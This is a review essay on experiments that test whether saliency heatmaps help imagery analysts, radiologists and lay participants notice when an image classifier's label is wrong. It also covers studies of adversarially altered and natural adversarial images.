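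A heatmap on the vehicle gives an analyst some reason to trust the label "launcher", because it rules out the possibility that the classifier responded only to the road, which would be no basis for that label. How much it should reassure her depends on how often wrong labels come with equally good heatmaps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of labels are right, and that the heatmap falls on the vehicle for 95% of right labels and 80% of wrong ones. Seeing a heatmap on the vehicle should then raise her estimate that the label is right from 90% to only about 91%.

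BagNet always predicts the label with the strongest heatmap, so participants in HIVE could identify its prediction by finding the reddest of four heatmaps. They still did badly, and Kim and colleagues conclude that heatmaps for competing labels probably look similar to the human eye. According to Müller, a study of digits by Cau and colleagues (2023) found that heatmaps made people agree more with the classifier's low-confidence predictions and less with its high-confidence ones.

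Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, offer a mathematical account of how people read a heatmap. They propose that people start by assuming that the classifier will see what they see. People then compare the heatmap with the one they would have drawn themselves for each possible label, and shift towards the label that fits best. Yang and colleagues write this as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

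$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $e$ is the heatmap and $c$ is a label. $P(c \mid x)$ is how likely a person thinks it is, before seeing the heatmap, that the classifier chose $c$. The fit between heatmap and label is

$$p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda \exp\big[-\lambda\,(1 - s_c)\big]$$

where $s_c$ is the similarity between the real heatmap and the one the person would have drawn for $c$. It is 1 if they match in every pixel, apart from overall brightness, and 0 if they don't overlap at all. The constant $\lambda$ sets how quickly the fit falls off as the two maps diverge, and Yang and colleagues estimate it from people's answers.

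Suppose the classifier's label for the vehicle in the clearing is hidden, and the analyst has to guess whether it is "launcher" or "crane". She thinks the vehicle is a crane, so she gives "launcher" only a 30% chance. The heatmap has a similarity of 0.9 to the one she would draw for a launcher and 0.5 to the one she would draw for a crane. If $\lambda$ is 3, the heatmap fits "launcher" 3.3 times better, and her estimate rises from 30% to 59%. But if the vehicle is so small that she would draw the same patch for both labels, the heatmap fits both equally well and her estimate stays at 30%.

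To test the theory, Yang and colleagues showed people 89 photographs, of which the classifier had labeled 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. They asked which of two labels the classifier had chosen, and one of the two was always the true label. Another 137 people supplied the imagined heatmaps by circling the parts of each photograph that mattered for one label or the other.

The 41 people without heatmaps expected the classifier to give the true label in 73% of trials, which fits the idea that people expect it to label images as they would. The 46 people with heatmaps were about 14 percentage points more accurate at predicting its answer when it was wrong, but about 3 points less accurate when it was right. The formula's predictions for individual photographs correlated closely with people's answers (0.86, where 1 means identical rankings).

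Heatmaps raised people's scores by an average of 8 points across all 89 photographs, but the classifier was wrong about two thirds of them, far more than a usable tool would be. If only one label in ten were wrong and the gains and losses stayed the same, heatmaps would lower people's scores by about one point. The heatmaps varied considerably in quality, and people did worse with them on 33 of the photographs.

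*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found a similarly modest benefit. Heatmaps significantly improved people's predictions of a classifier's output, but only to 60.7% correct, and did not affect their confidence in their answers. The heatmaps were of negligible use for objects the classifier had missed, the situation an analyst faces when a classifier misses a launcher under a net.

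Both experiments asked people to guess the classifier's label, but the analyst studying the vehicle in the clearing can read it. Yang and colleagues did not test whether people believe the label once they see it, but their theory suggests how a heatmap might mislead her. If it highlights the area she would have marked, it strengthens her assumption that the classifier identifies the vehicle the way she does. She may then treat the label as a second opinion that agrees with hers, even though both may be based on the same long tube.

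### Finding a classifier's wrong cues

The strongest argument for heatmaps is that they can expose a classifier that has learned a wrong cue, such as the snow behind the wolves. Müller found the most consistent benefits in studies that tested this use. Two research groups that she cites also interviewed or observed professional developers, who used heatmaps to form and test ideas about which features a network relied on and why it failed on new images.

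Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested whether heatmaps show that a classifier is using a wrong cue and whether people act on it. They trained a classifier on photographs in which every bird had a sky behind it and every dog had a bamboo forest. The classifier still told the two apart 97% of the time when the pictures showed only sky or bamboo, so it had learned the backgrounds. The heatmaps marked the background.

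They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs with a classifier's labels and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale. For a sound classifier, the median ratings with three kinds of heatmap were 4, 4 and 3. For one that relied on backgrounds, they were 2, 2 and 3. Most people said that this classifier's heatmaps did not mark the part of the image they expected, but some people still recommended it.

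People gave lower ratings to a classifier that had learned from mislabelled photographs, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but they overwhelmingly based those ratings on the labels it assigned, not the heatmaps. Everyone who gave these ratings saw heatmaps, so the ratings can't show how much the heatmaps contributed. They do suggest that people often notice an odd heatmap without rejecting the classifier.

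The snow and the bamboo were also cues that anyone can see and name. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder case in which the viewer doesn't know beforehand what the wrong cue might be. Heatmaps and two other types of explanation did not reliably reveal it, especially when the cue was subtle, like a slight blur in the background. Heatmaps also sometimes pointed to a wrong cue in classifiers that didn't use one. According to Müller's summary of the paper's user study, heatmaps helped people detect wrong cues only under some conditions, and explanations that named concepts helped more.

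The question isn't settled. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal wrong cues that people didn't already know about, and proposes a way to score types of explanation on how well they do this. The score would help an agency choose a method, but people still have to recognise what the explanation shows them.

Müller reports that even some professional developers, when using heatmaps to look for wrong cues, stopped after finding one apparent problem in a few images, so they did not know whether it affected the whole data set. An agency can avoid this mistake by checking heatmaps for many images with known contents before it issues a tool. The people who do this checking need the heatmaps, but the analysts who later use the tool may not.

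## What experiments with doctors found when the classifier was wrong

Doctors who read medical images resemble imagery analysts more than online workers do, because they have years of training, search grey pictures for signs that may be only a few pixels wide, and have to weigh misses against false alarms. Several research teams have shown such doctors a classifier's output with and without a heatmap. The heatmap's effect ranged from slight harm to halving the classifier errors that doctors accepted.

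The wrong outputs in these experiments, though, are either a classifier's ordinary mistakes or errors that the researchers planted. Most of them are closer to misidentifying a lorry than to being fooled by a decoy, because nobody is trying to disguise a disease.

### Healthy eyes and healthy lungs

In a 2019 study in *Ophthalmology*, Sayres and colleagues asked ten ophthalmologists to grade 1,796 photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. The doctors worked without help, with a neural network's grade, or with the grade and a heatmap made by integrated gradients, the method that Chu and colleagues used on faces. They caught 79.4% of the moderate and severe cases without help, 87.5% with the grade, and 88.7% with the grade and heatmap.

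However, doctors who saw the grade and heatmap were less accurate on healthy eyes than doctors who had no help. A healthy eye has the lowest grade on the scale, so any mistake on one is an overdiagnosis. One possible reason is that a heatmap usually highlights something, even in a photograph of a healthy eye, and a doctor who looks hard at the highlighted spot may start to see damage there. An imagery analyst could mistake a bush for a vehicle in the same way.

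In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked at 50 chest X-rays and decided whether each showed at least one lesion. Those who saw a classifier's output with an explanation had a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of diseased images a reader gets right and the share of healthy ones) of 83.8%, against 79.1% for those who saw the output alone. Both groups found 90.4% of the diseased lungs, so the whole gain must have come from the healthy ones. These figures imply that the radiologists with explanations correctly cleared about 77% of the healthy lungs and the others about 68%. The averages combine images the classifier got right with images it got wrong.

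### Errors that researchers planted

Jabbour and colleagues studied how clinicians respond to wrong outputs in a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. They gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The clinicians saw a sound model's predictions for some patients and a deliberately biased model's predictions for others. One biased model, for example, tended to diagnose pneumonia in very old patients. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

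Without any model, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how far each kind of help moved that figure.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 |
| Sound model and heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model and heatmap | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by eleven points, and adding heatmaps recovered about two of them. That gain was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a useful benefit remains possible. Most of the harm remained even with heatmaps, although regulators and developers had hoped that explanations would let clinicians spot a biased model.

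In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) asked 92 radiologists, about two thirds of them in Iran and the rest in Europe, to read 15 mammograms. The radiologists scored each breast on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which low numbers mean nothing worrying and 5 means that cancer is very likely. The researchers made up a suggested score for each of the 30 breasts, presented it as coming from an AI, and deliberately made 8 of the suggestions wrong. Six were wrong by one point and two by two points, with half too high and half too low.

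The radiologists got 78% of their scores right when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. In one part of the experiment, they were randomly assigned to see the suggestion alone, the suggestion with a heatmap, or the suggestion with a heatmap and a chart of features such as the shape and margin of the mass. The three groups did not differ significantly in their errors.

The radiologists opened the heatmaps in 83% of the cases where they could and kept them open for 13% of the reading time on average. They looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases, so the third group's result is weak evidence about the chart's effect.

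This null result is weaker than the total of 92 radiologists suggests, because they were split into seven groups, four of which tested whether introductory videos about AI changed their attitude to it. If the groups were roughly equal in size, each had about 13 radiologists. A halving of accepted errors would probably have shown up in groups that small, but a modest benefit could easily have been missed.

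### Text that persuades, heatmaps that sometimes warn

Both experiments treat a heatmap as either present or absent. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, also measured how good each explanation was. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays in four blocks of 20. The screen showed an X-ray, some facts about the patient and one finding that a classifier had suggested, such as pneumonia. The participant rated the finding as definitely present, maybe present or not present.

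In one block, readers saw only the label. In the others they also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, a short written justification from the model, or both. The same network produced all the labels, though readers thought each block came from a different AI. Kayser and colleagues picked the X-rays so that 30% of the labels were wrong. The network had really made these mistakes, and each came with its own explanation.

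The four conditions did not differ significantly across all 80 X-rays. But when the classifier's label was wrong, readers who saw only the text were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only the heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. Overall, text-only readers agreed with the classifier 67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

Three experienced radiologists had also rated every explanation from 1 to 7 for how much of its content was medically correct. An explanation can score well on this scale even when the label is wrong, because a classifier can suggest the wrong disease and still mark, or describe, a shadow that is really there. A medically correct explanation may also be unfaithful, meaning it has little to do with what drove the network. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median rating and named the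 four combinations of high or low rating with right or wrong label.

| | Explanation mostly right | Explanation mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Label right** | Convincing: the reader accepts a correct label | Confusing: the reader doubts a correct label |
| **Label wrong** | Misleading: the reader accepts an error | Revealing: the reader notices an error |

In one X-ray, the classifier wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and the highly rated explanations led readers to agree. In another, it wrongly suggested atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and the poorly rated explanations helped readers see the mistake. Readers were 4.9 points less accurate with heatmaps than with the label alone when a good explanation came with a wrong label (misleading) or a poor one came with a correct label (confusing). Part of that loss comes from readers rejecting correct labels. The clearest figure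 for misleading cases alone is that readers were 10.1 points more likely to agree with a wrong label when it came with a mostly correct text explanation than when it came with none. A good decoy would be a misleading case, because the label is wrong but the tube and chassis that the heatmap marks are really there.

When the explanation matched the label, readers were most accurate with text and heatmap together, by 4.5 points over the heatmap alone and 7.1 points over the text alone. Kayser and colleagues suggest that readers combined the two to work out whether the classifier was right.

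However, the readers ranked the AI with text first on average and the AI with heatmaps last, below the one with no explanation. They also judged the AI with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. Their low opinion of the heatmaps may have protected them, because people check a tool more carefully when they think it is poor.

Prinster and colleagues (*Radiology*, 2024) compared explanations that highlight part of the image with explanations that show similar past cases. Their 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read chest X-rays alongside simulated AI advice. When the advice was right, they were 92.8% accurate with highlighted regions and 85.3% with similar cases. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 23.6% and 26.1%, respectively. Highlighting also led physicians to accept the advice sooner, whether or not it was correct. This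 could save time for an analyst working through hundreds of images, but it would also leave her less time to notice a wrong label.

### The experiment in which heatmaps halved the errors

The strongest result in favour of heatmaps comes from a team led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. *European Radiology* published the paper in 2026, and the trade-press article *AI can mislead radiologists*, from AuntMinnieEurope, describes the design. Six breast radiologists, two each with low, medium and high experience, read 200 mammography examinations three times, at least a month apart: without help, with an AI's recommendation, and with the recommendation and a Grad-CAM heatmap. The researchers had shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category on a scale like BI-RADS, without telling the radiologists.

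The radiologists saw the recommendation before making a decision in half of the altered cases, and after a first reading in the other half. In the second group, the researchers counted how often a radiologist changed a correct first answer to match the wrong recommendation. Each cell of the table covers 180 decisions, 30 from each reader.

| When the wrong recommendation appeared | Followed, without heatmap | Followed, with heatmap |
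|---|---|---|
| Before the radiologist's decision | 65 (36.1%) | 32 (17.8%) |
| After a first reading | 61 (33.9%) | 31 (17.2%) |

If heatmaps were responsible for this entire drop, they prevented half of the errors the AI would otherwise have caused, but there are several reasons to expect a smaller effect.

The order of the sessions may have affected the results. AuntMinnieEurope calls the three conditions sequential and lists the heatmap last. If all six radiologists followed that order, they had read the same 200 examinations twice, including once with the AI, before they saw a heatmap. By then they may have learned to distrust the AI or remembered the unusual cases. A month's gap weakens memory for single images, but it doesn't undo practice. If three of the readers had seen the heatmaps before the AI's recommendations alone, the team could have separated the effect of the heatmaps from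 that of the session order.

The published statistics are also hard to square with the raw counts. The odds of following a wrong recommendation are the number followed divided by the number rejected. For advice shown first, these were 65/115 without heatmaps and 32/148 with them, so the crude odds ratio is

$$\frac{32/148}{65/115} \approx 0.38$$

The paper's statistical model, which adjusts for other differences, gives an odds ratio of 0.56. At the starting rate of 36.1%, that leaves about 24% of wrong recommendations followed, so heatmaps would have prevented a third of the errors rather than half. Adjusting for differences between readers and between images usually moves an odds ratio further from 1, but here it moved closer.

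The model's 95% confidence interval, 0.44 to 0.71, is also oddly narrow. A simple calculation from the 360 decisions, treating each as independent, gives roughly 0.23 to 0.62. On the logarithmic scale used for odds ratios, the published interval is half as wide, which would normally require about four times as many decisions. The model may have used more data than the altered cases, or measured something slightly different from the counts. Both ratios favour heatmaps, so the discrepancy affects the likely size of the benefit more than its direction.

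All 360 decisions come from six readers at one hospital, two at each level of experience. The least experienced pair followed 41.7% of wrong recommendations shown first without heatmaps and 20.0% with them. For the most experienced pair, the rate fell from 30.0% to about one in six. One unusually careful reader in a pair could shift these figures considerably, and the paper warns against relying on them.

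The reported figures also do not show whether the radiologists became better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones or only harder to persuade. On the unaltered cases, their accuracy rose from 86.2% without help to 90.1% with the recommendation and heatmap, which at least suggests that they had not begun rejecting every recommendation.

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, a later commentary for radiology trainees, Pesapane writes that a saliency map can make an incorrect assessment feel more convincing. He wants radiologists to treat the map as a prompt to look again.

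### What could reconcile the results

The size of the errors doesn't explain why the experiments' results differed. The Milan team shifted every altered recommendation by one category, a change small enough to be plausible. Most of the wrong suggestions that Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues planted were also off by one, on the same kind of image, and their heatmaps made no significant difference. Larger errors weren't obvious either. In that study, the radiologists' scores were furthest from the truth on the two breasts where the suggestion was off by two points.

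The direction of the error may matter more. In the same experiment, radiologists scored a breast too low in 73% of cases when the suggestion was too low, and too high in 58% of cases when it was too high. This is weak evidence because there were only four suggestions of each kind, and it concerns the suggestions, not the heatmaps. For an imagery analyst, a suggestion that is too low is like a harmless label on a camouflaged launcher.

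Skill is a more natural explanation, since the junior radiologists in Milan gained the most in percentage points, but in relative terms the junior and senior pairs both cut their rate by about half. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no significant difference in errors between radiologists with more and less experience of reading mammograms, and more than half of their participants read fewer than ten a week. Kayser and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which visual explanations improved the diagnoses of doctors who were not specialists in the task. According to that paper's title, the finding applies only to correct advice, so it can't show that less skilled readers use heatmaps to catch errors.

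The order of reading can't explain the difference either. In Milan, radiologists followed wrong recommendations about as often after making a first reading as without one, whether or not they saw heatmaps. The count for those who had made a first reading is stricter because it includes only cases where a radiologist gave up a correct answer, so reading first offered less protection than one might expect.

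The most promising explanation for the different results is that heatmaps help when they clash with the wrong label. In Kayser's experiment they sometimes did, because a network that misreads an X-ray may also be relying on the wrong part of the image, and the heatmaps helped in those cases. In the mammography experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, a senior radiologist drew the heatmaps by hand, marking the area most likely to look diseased. Such a heatmap looks reasonable beside almost any score, so it gave the readers little reason to question a wrong one.

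The Milan researchers altered the network's recommendations but not the network itself. If they computed the heatmaps from its original output, the heatmaps would not have matched the altered recommendations. A radiologist might have seen a raised category beside a heatmap with no clear focus, or a lowered one beside a sharp red spot on a mass, and that mismatch would have exposed the planted error. This clue is absent when the network makes a real error, because the same network also produces the heatmap.

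A mismatch between the heatmap and the label is a poor warning of error if it also occurs when the label is correct. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of explanation methods for mammograms, none of which had tested the explanations on readers. One study checked whether the hottest point of a heatmap fell inside a box that a radiologist had drawn around the lesion. With Grad-CAM, it did so 41% of the time, and hardly more often for cancers that the classifier had correctly detected. A reader who took an off-target heatmap as a sign of error would therefore doubt most of the correct detections too.

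So the Milan heatmaps may have helped simply by making the radiologists look for longer. Kayser's readers spent 36.0 seconds on an X-ray without an explanation and 39.6 seconds with a heatmap. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found that radiologists were more accurate on the mammograms they spent longer on. If extra attention is what helps, an instruction to check again might help as much as a heatmap, but none of these experiments included such an instruction.

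## What happens when the image is made to deceive the classifier

The Milan researchers changed only the recommendation, but an opponent who alters an image fools the network that also produces the heatmap. The analyst should still be able to catch the error, since the label will usually look odd to her and a red patch in a strange place might show her why the network got it wrong. Experiments with deceptive images support this only weakly, and mostly for objects that people recognise without help.

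### Eight patches instead of a picture

Stock and Cisse took photographs in 20 categories from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories that researchers use as a standard test for classifiers, and altered them to fool a network. Their attack moves every pixel a tiny fixed step in whichever direction makes the network more wrong, and repeats this up to ten times:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(g(x_t), y)\big)$$

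Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $g$ is the network, $\ell$ is the error, which grows as the network's output moves away from the true label $y$, and $\epsilon$ is the step size. The gradient measures how the error changes with each pixel. The attack cut the network's accuracy from 77.31% to 7.96%.

Five online workers then looked at each altered photograph with its false label and said whether the label was relevant to the picture. Stock and Cisse counted a label as accepted if at least four of the five said yes. Workers accepted 22.01% of the false labels. Three days later, workers answered the same question about LIME explanations of the same labels. Each explanation showed only the eight patches of the photograph that counted most towards the false label. Acceptance rose to 30.80%.

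This looks like a rise in overreliance, but Stock and Cisse wrote that explanations mitigate the attack. They reasoned that the false label often fits something in the picture. For example, the network called a jeep an ambulance, and the explanation points to a red cross on the jeep. A user who sees this may agree that the label is reasonable, so the mistake does less damage to their confidence in the network.

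Their other results make this reading more plausible. They also asked workers about the network's ordinary mistakes on unaltered ImageNet photographs, and for 58% of those "wrong" labels, at least four of five workers agreed with the network. Many ImageNet photographs show several things but have only one official label, so a network that answers "wing" for a picture of an airliner counts as wrong. Some of the false labels that workers accepted on altered images must likewise have named something that was in the picture.

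Stock and Cisse looked at images whose labels workers rejected when they saw the whole photograph but accepted when they saw the explanation. In some, the patches revealed a real object that matched the label, such as a tripod, so accepting it corrected the official label. In others, the patches showed an ambiguous part of the picture that could plausibly be a "torch" or "honeycomb", although neither label looked right in the full photograph. In those cases, the attack fooled the workers as well as the classifier. Stock and Cisse don't report how many images fall into each group.

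The design also prevents a clear answer, because workers saw the patches instead of the whole picture and so lost most of the evidence against the label. An intelligence tool would do the same if it showed an analyst only the part of the image that the heatmap highlighted, hid the surrounding clearing, and asked whether that part could be a launcher. No tool should do that, and the rise of almost nine points may come from the missing picture and not from the heatmap. The comparison also included no correct labels, so we can't tell whether the patches made workers more likely to accept any label, right or wrong.

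### Everyday objects and dog breeds

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, kept the whole photograph on the screen and included a prediction-only condition. Their 320 lay participants each judged 30 labels by answering yes-or-no questions such as "Is this basset?". Half of them saw ImageNet photographs, mostly of everyday things, and half saw photographs of 120 dog breeds. For each group, the researchers used 150 photographs that the network labelled correctly, 150 unaltered photographs that it got wrong and 150 that they had altered to fool it. Participants saw a random mix of the three types, and nobody told them that some images had been altered.

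The alterations were stronger than Stock and Cisse's. With weaker ones, the network usually recovered the correct label after JPEG compression. An opponent who tampers with image files would face the same problem if the agency's system compresses them.

Every participant saw the label, the confidence score, a short definition of the label and three sample photographs of the named category. One group saw nothing more. A second group also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, and a third saw a heatmap made with Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the set of pixels of a given size that gives the label its highest score. A fourth saw a map from a separate program that marks the most conspicuous object in a picture without using the classifier. The last group saw an example-based explanation, made up of the three training photographs from the named category that were most similar to the image in the network's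 representation.

The supplement to *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* gives the share of correct labels that each group accepted. The paper shows the results for altered images in a chart, but readers can calculate the figures from its published averages.

| Shown with label and confidence | Objects: right labels accepted | Objects: labels on altered images accepted | Dogs: right labels accepted | Dogs: labels on altered images accepted |
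|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 86% | 29% | 75% | 32% |
| Grad-CAM | 89% | 30% | 78% | 35% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 87% | 25% | 79% | 41% |
| Most conspicuous object | 84% | 28% | 71% | 33% |
| Similar training photographs | 89% | 25% | 80% | 42% |

For everyday objects, the heatmaps made little difference or helped people slightly. For dogs, every addition was associated with greater acceptance of the false labels, by one to ten points.

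The paper's significance tests pool all three kinds of image rather than testing the altered ones separately. For objects, people shown similar photographs were significantly more accurate than those shown Grad-CAM or the map of the conspicuous object, and the three kinds of map did not differ significantly from one another. For dogs, people shown similar photographs or Extremal Perturbation did significantly worse than people shown only the label. Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from the label alone on either set. Each figure for altered images rests on roughly 300 to 350 answers, so chance would not usually produce a gap of ten points, but it could easily produce Grad-CAM's four-point gap on dogs.

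Here, $d'$ measures people's skill at telling right labels from those on altered images, and the criterion measures their strictness, with lower values meaning they were readier to agree. For dogs, with the label and confidence alone, $d'$ was about 1.16 and the criterion −0.10. With Grad-CAM, $d'$ was 1.15 and the criterion −0.19, so people seemed readier to agree but about equally skilled. With Extremal Perturbation, $d'$ fell to 1.02 and the criterion to −0.30, so people seemed both readier to agree and somewhat less skilled. For objects, $d'$ was slightly higher with Grad-CAM (1.76 against 1.62). These are rough figures calculated from group averages.

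Nguyen and colleagues suggest that heatmaps failed on dogs because they tend to cover the face or the belly, which every breed has. In one example, the attack turned "cocker spaniel" into "Bedlington terrier", the heatmaps marked the dog's belly, and people accepted the label. The similar photographs failed because the attack usually changed the label to a similar breed, such as from collie to Shetland sheepdog, so they showed dogs that a layperson couldn't distinguish from the one in the picture. Similar photographs worked well when the false label was a distinctive bird. In one case, anyone could see that the three lorikeets on the screen had different colours from the bee-eater in the photograph.

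The map of the conspicuous object instead made people stricter, and those who saw it rejected the most labels. On the network's ordinary mistakes with dogs, they accepted 54% of the wrong labels, compared with 58% with no map, 61% with Grad-CAM and 68% with Extremal Perturbation. They also accepted the fewest correct labels. Nguyen and colleagues attributed the low acceptance to the poor quality of the maps, which often covered the whole dog or something irrelevant. An agency that measured only how often people caught errors would have ranked this map, which does not depend on the classifier, above both genuine heatmaps.

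The results for similar photographs show most clearly how an opponent can change which display is best. Nguyen and colleagues reweighted their results, excluding altered images, to match how often each kind of dog photograph occurs in the full collection. On that mix, people shown similar photographs were 82.9% accurate, and people shown only the label and confidence were 76.5% accurate. On altered dog photographs, people shown similar photographs did worse, at 58.1% against 68.5%. If altered images were added to the mix, similar photographs would remain the better display until about 38% of all images were altered, assuming that all errors are equally serious.

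People caught the attacks more often than the network's own mistakes. When shown only the label and confidence, they rejected 68% of the false labels on altered dog photographs but only 42% of the wrong labels on unaltered ones. A photograph that a network mislabels without any tampering is often blurred, cropped or crowded, which makes it hard for people too, whereas an altered photograph of a collie still shows the collie clearly. Some of the "mistakes" were also disputable. Among ordinary object photographs on which the network was unsure, about 63% of those misjudged by people who were shown similar photographs had questionable official labels.

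Nguyen and colleagues repeated the object test with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning. The five with Grad-CAM judged 69.6% of the labels on altered images correctly, almost the same as the laypeople with Grad-CAM (70.0%). The six with similar photographs got 73.4%. The groups are too small for any firm comparison, and no expert worked without an explanation, but there is no sign that knowing how a heatmap works protects a person from accepting a wrong label. Imagery analysts have a different kind of expertise, in what the picture shows, and neither group had that for dogs.

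They also checked whether standard automatic scores identify the heatmaps that help people. All three scores compare a heatmap with a box drawn by a person around the object. The first is based on whether the hottest point falls inside the box. The second divides the area the box and heatmap share by the total area they cover, and the third counts a heatmap as correct if that ratio is above one half. For Grad-CAM on objects, the scores correlated only weakly with human accuracy, from 0.15 to 0.22. For Extremal Perturbation, and for Grad-CAM on dogs, the correlations were practically zero, from −0.12 to 0.07. People often judged correctly even when the heatmap missed the object. The comparison covers only correct labels, so it does not show whether a well-placed heatmap does harm when the label is wrong, though the cocker spaniel example suggests it can.

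### Photographs that fool a network without any tampering

Natural adversarial images are unaltered photographs that a network confidently misclassifies, even though people recognise the object at once. In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) tested whether heatmaps help people predict these errors.

In one study, 160 participants saw 89 photographs. About a third were labelled correctly, a third were ordinary mistakes and a third were natural adversarial images. For each photograph, participants chose which of two labels the network had given. When the network was wrong, the options were its label and the true one, such as "breastplate" and "accordion" for a picture of an accordion. Forty people saw no explanation, 40 saw heatmaps, 40 saw four example photographs, and 40 saw both heatmaps and examples.

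Folke and colleagues published the results as coefficients of a logistic regression, a statistical model that adds up effects on a scale of log odds. A sum $x$ on that scale converts to a probability by

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

For adversarial images without an explanation, the coefficient is −1.06, which corresponds to 26% correct. Heatmaps add 1.01, which brings the sum to −0.05 and the percentage correct to 49%. The other conditions convert the same way, for a typical participant and category.

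| Network's label | No explanation | Heatmap | Examples | Heatmap and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 97% | 95% | 88% | 88% |
| Wrong, ordinary photograph | 27% | 44% | 32% | 39% |
| Wrong, natural adversarial image | 26% | 49% | 35% | 47% |

This is the best result for heatmaps on deceptive images, and Folke and colleagues conclude that heatmaps make people better at catching a network's errors. They say heatmaps helped about four times as much as examples on adversarial images, though by their own coefficients it was closer to twice. Heatmaps presumably help more on adversarial images because a network that labels an accordion a breastplate is also relying on an odd part of the picture.

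With two options, however, 49% is no better than guessing. Without heatmaps, people did much worse than chance because they assumed that the network had classified the picture as an accordion, as they would. The heatmaps made them doubt this but did not enable them to tell which label the network had chosen. Such doubt could help someone decide which of a network's outputs to check when the labels are hidden. It is less useful to an analyst who can see the label "breastplate" beside a picture of an accordion and reject it without a heatmap.

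The result also isn't independent of the experiment by Yang and colleagues. The two papers share several authors, the same total of 89 photographs and the same kind of task, and they report similar effects, so they amount to a single finding.

### Whether the analyst can recognise the object herself

The results of these experiments seem to vary with the task and with whether the person could name the object without help. The benefit was clearest in an AI-focused task, which follows the pattern that Müller found. In image-focused tasks, heatmaps were neutral or slightly helpful for objects that people knew, but Extremal Perturbation was harmful for dog breeds.

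The data on what people knew don't fully support this. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants before each question whether they knew the category. With Grad-CAM, people judged 60.8% of known dog breeds correctly and 60.3% of unknown ones, and the gap for objects was also under one percentage point. But someone who says they know what a collie is may not be able to tell it from a Shetland sheepdog. The relevant skill may be telling similar categories apart, which nobody measured directly.

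If an opponent alters the image of the vehicle in the clearing so that the classifier labels a launcher "airliner", the analyst will dismiss the label on sight. If the label becomes "crane", she is in the position of the layperson with two similar dogs, because a red patch on the vehicle in the saliency map fits both labels. A sensible opponent would therefore aim for "crane", and similar classes may also be easier to confuse. In *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes*, Gulshad, Akata and colleagues (2019) attacked one classifier for 200 kinds of bird and another for 50 kinds of animal. Their weakest attack cut accuracy on the birds from 81% to 31%, but on the animals only from 93.5% to 70.5%.

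Gulshad and colleagues also show a photograph of a red-winged blackbird whose heatmap looks much the same before and after an attack makes the network misname the bird. They propose telling the user which named features changed, such as "orange wing" changing to "red head". This is a single example, and they did not test it on users, but it suggests that the heatmap would not alert an analyst when she most needs a warning. Whether an opponent can also manipulate the heatmap is a separate question from whether an ordinary heatmap helps.

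None of these experiments tested decoys, because every photograph showed the real thing, and an expert could have named it by looking closely.

### Heatmaps for spotting generated images

Generated images are closer to the decoy, since they deceive people as well as programs. A classifier can sort images into real and fake, and a heatmap can mark the signs of fakery. Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, tested such guidance with 1,560 people in research supported by the US Department of Defense. In the main experiment, 1,260 people first judged 18 faces without help, a third of them real. They then judged 18 more with the classifier's decision, an animated heatmap, or both. The heatmaps were class activation maps, a forerunner of Grad-CAM.

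People scored about 56% whether they worked unaided, saw only the heatmap, or saw both the heatmap and the classifier's decision. Those who saw only the decision scored 59%, or 61% when it came from a better classifier that the researchers had trained to attend to the regions people mark. That classifier's heatmaps were closer to the marks people drew, but they still did not help.

People agreed with the classifier more often when they saw its decision with a heatmap than when they saw the decision alone. Boyd and colleagues think that seeing both made people more confident in the classifier. That was a problem here because the standard classifier was right about 50% of the time and the better one about 60%. With a stronger classifier, more agreement could have raised accuracy. The researchers also tested simulated decisions that were 90% accurate, and people reached 63% accuracy, or 65%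 if they were told how accurate the decisions were. Those tests did not include heatmaps, so we can't tell from this experiment how a heatmap affects people who are using a good classifier.

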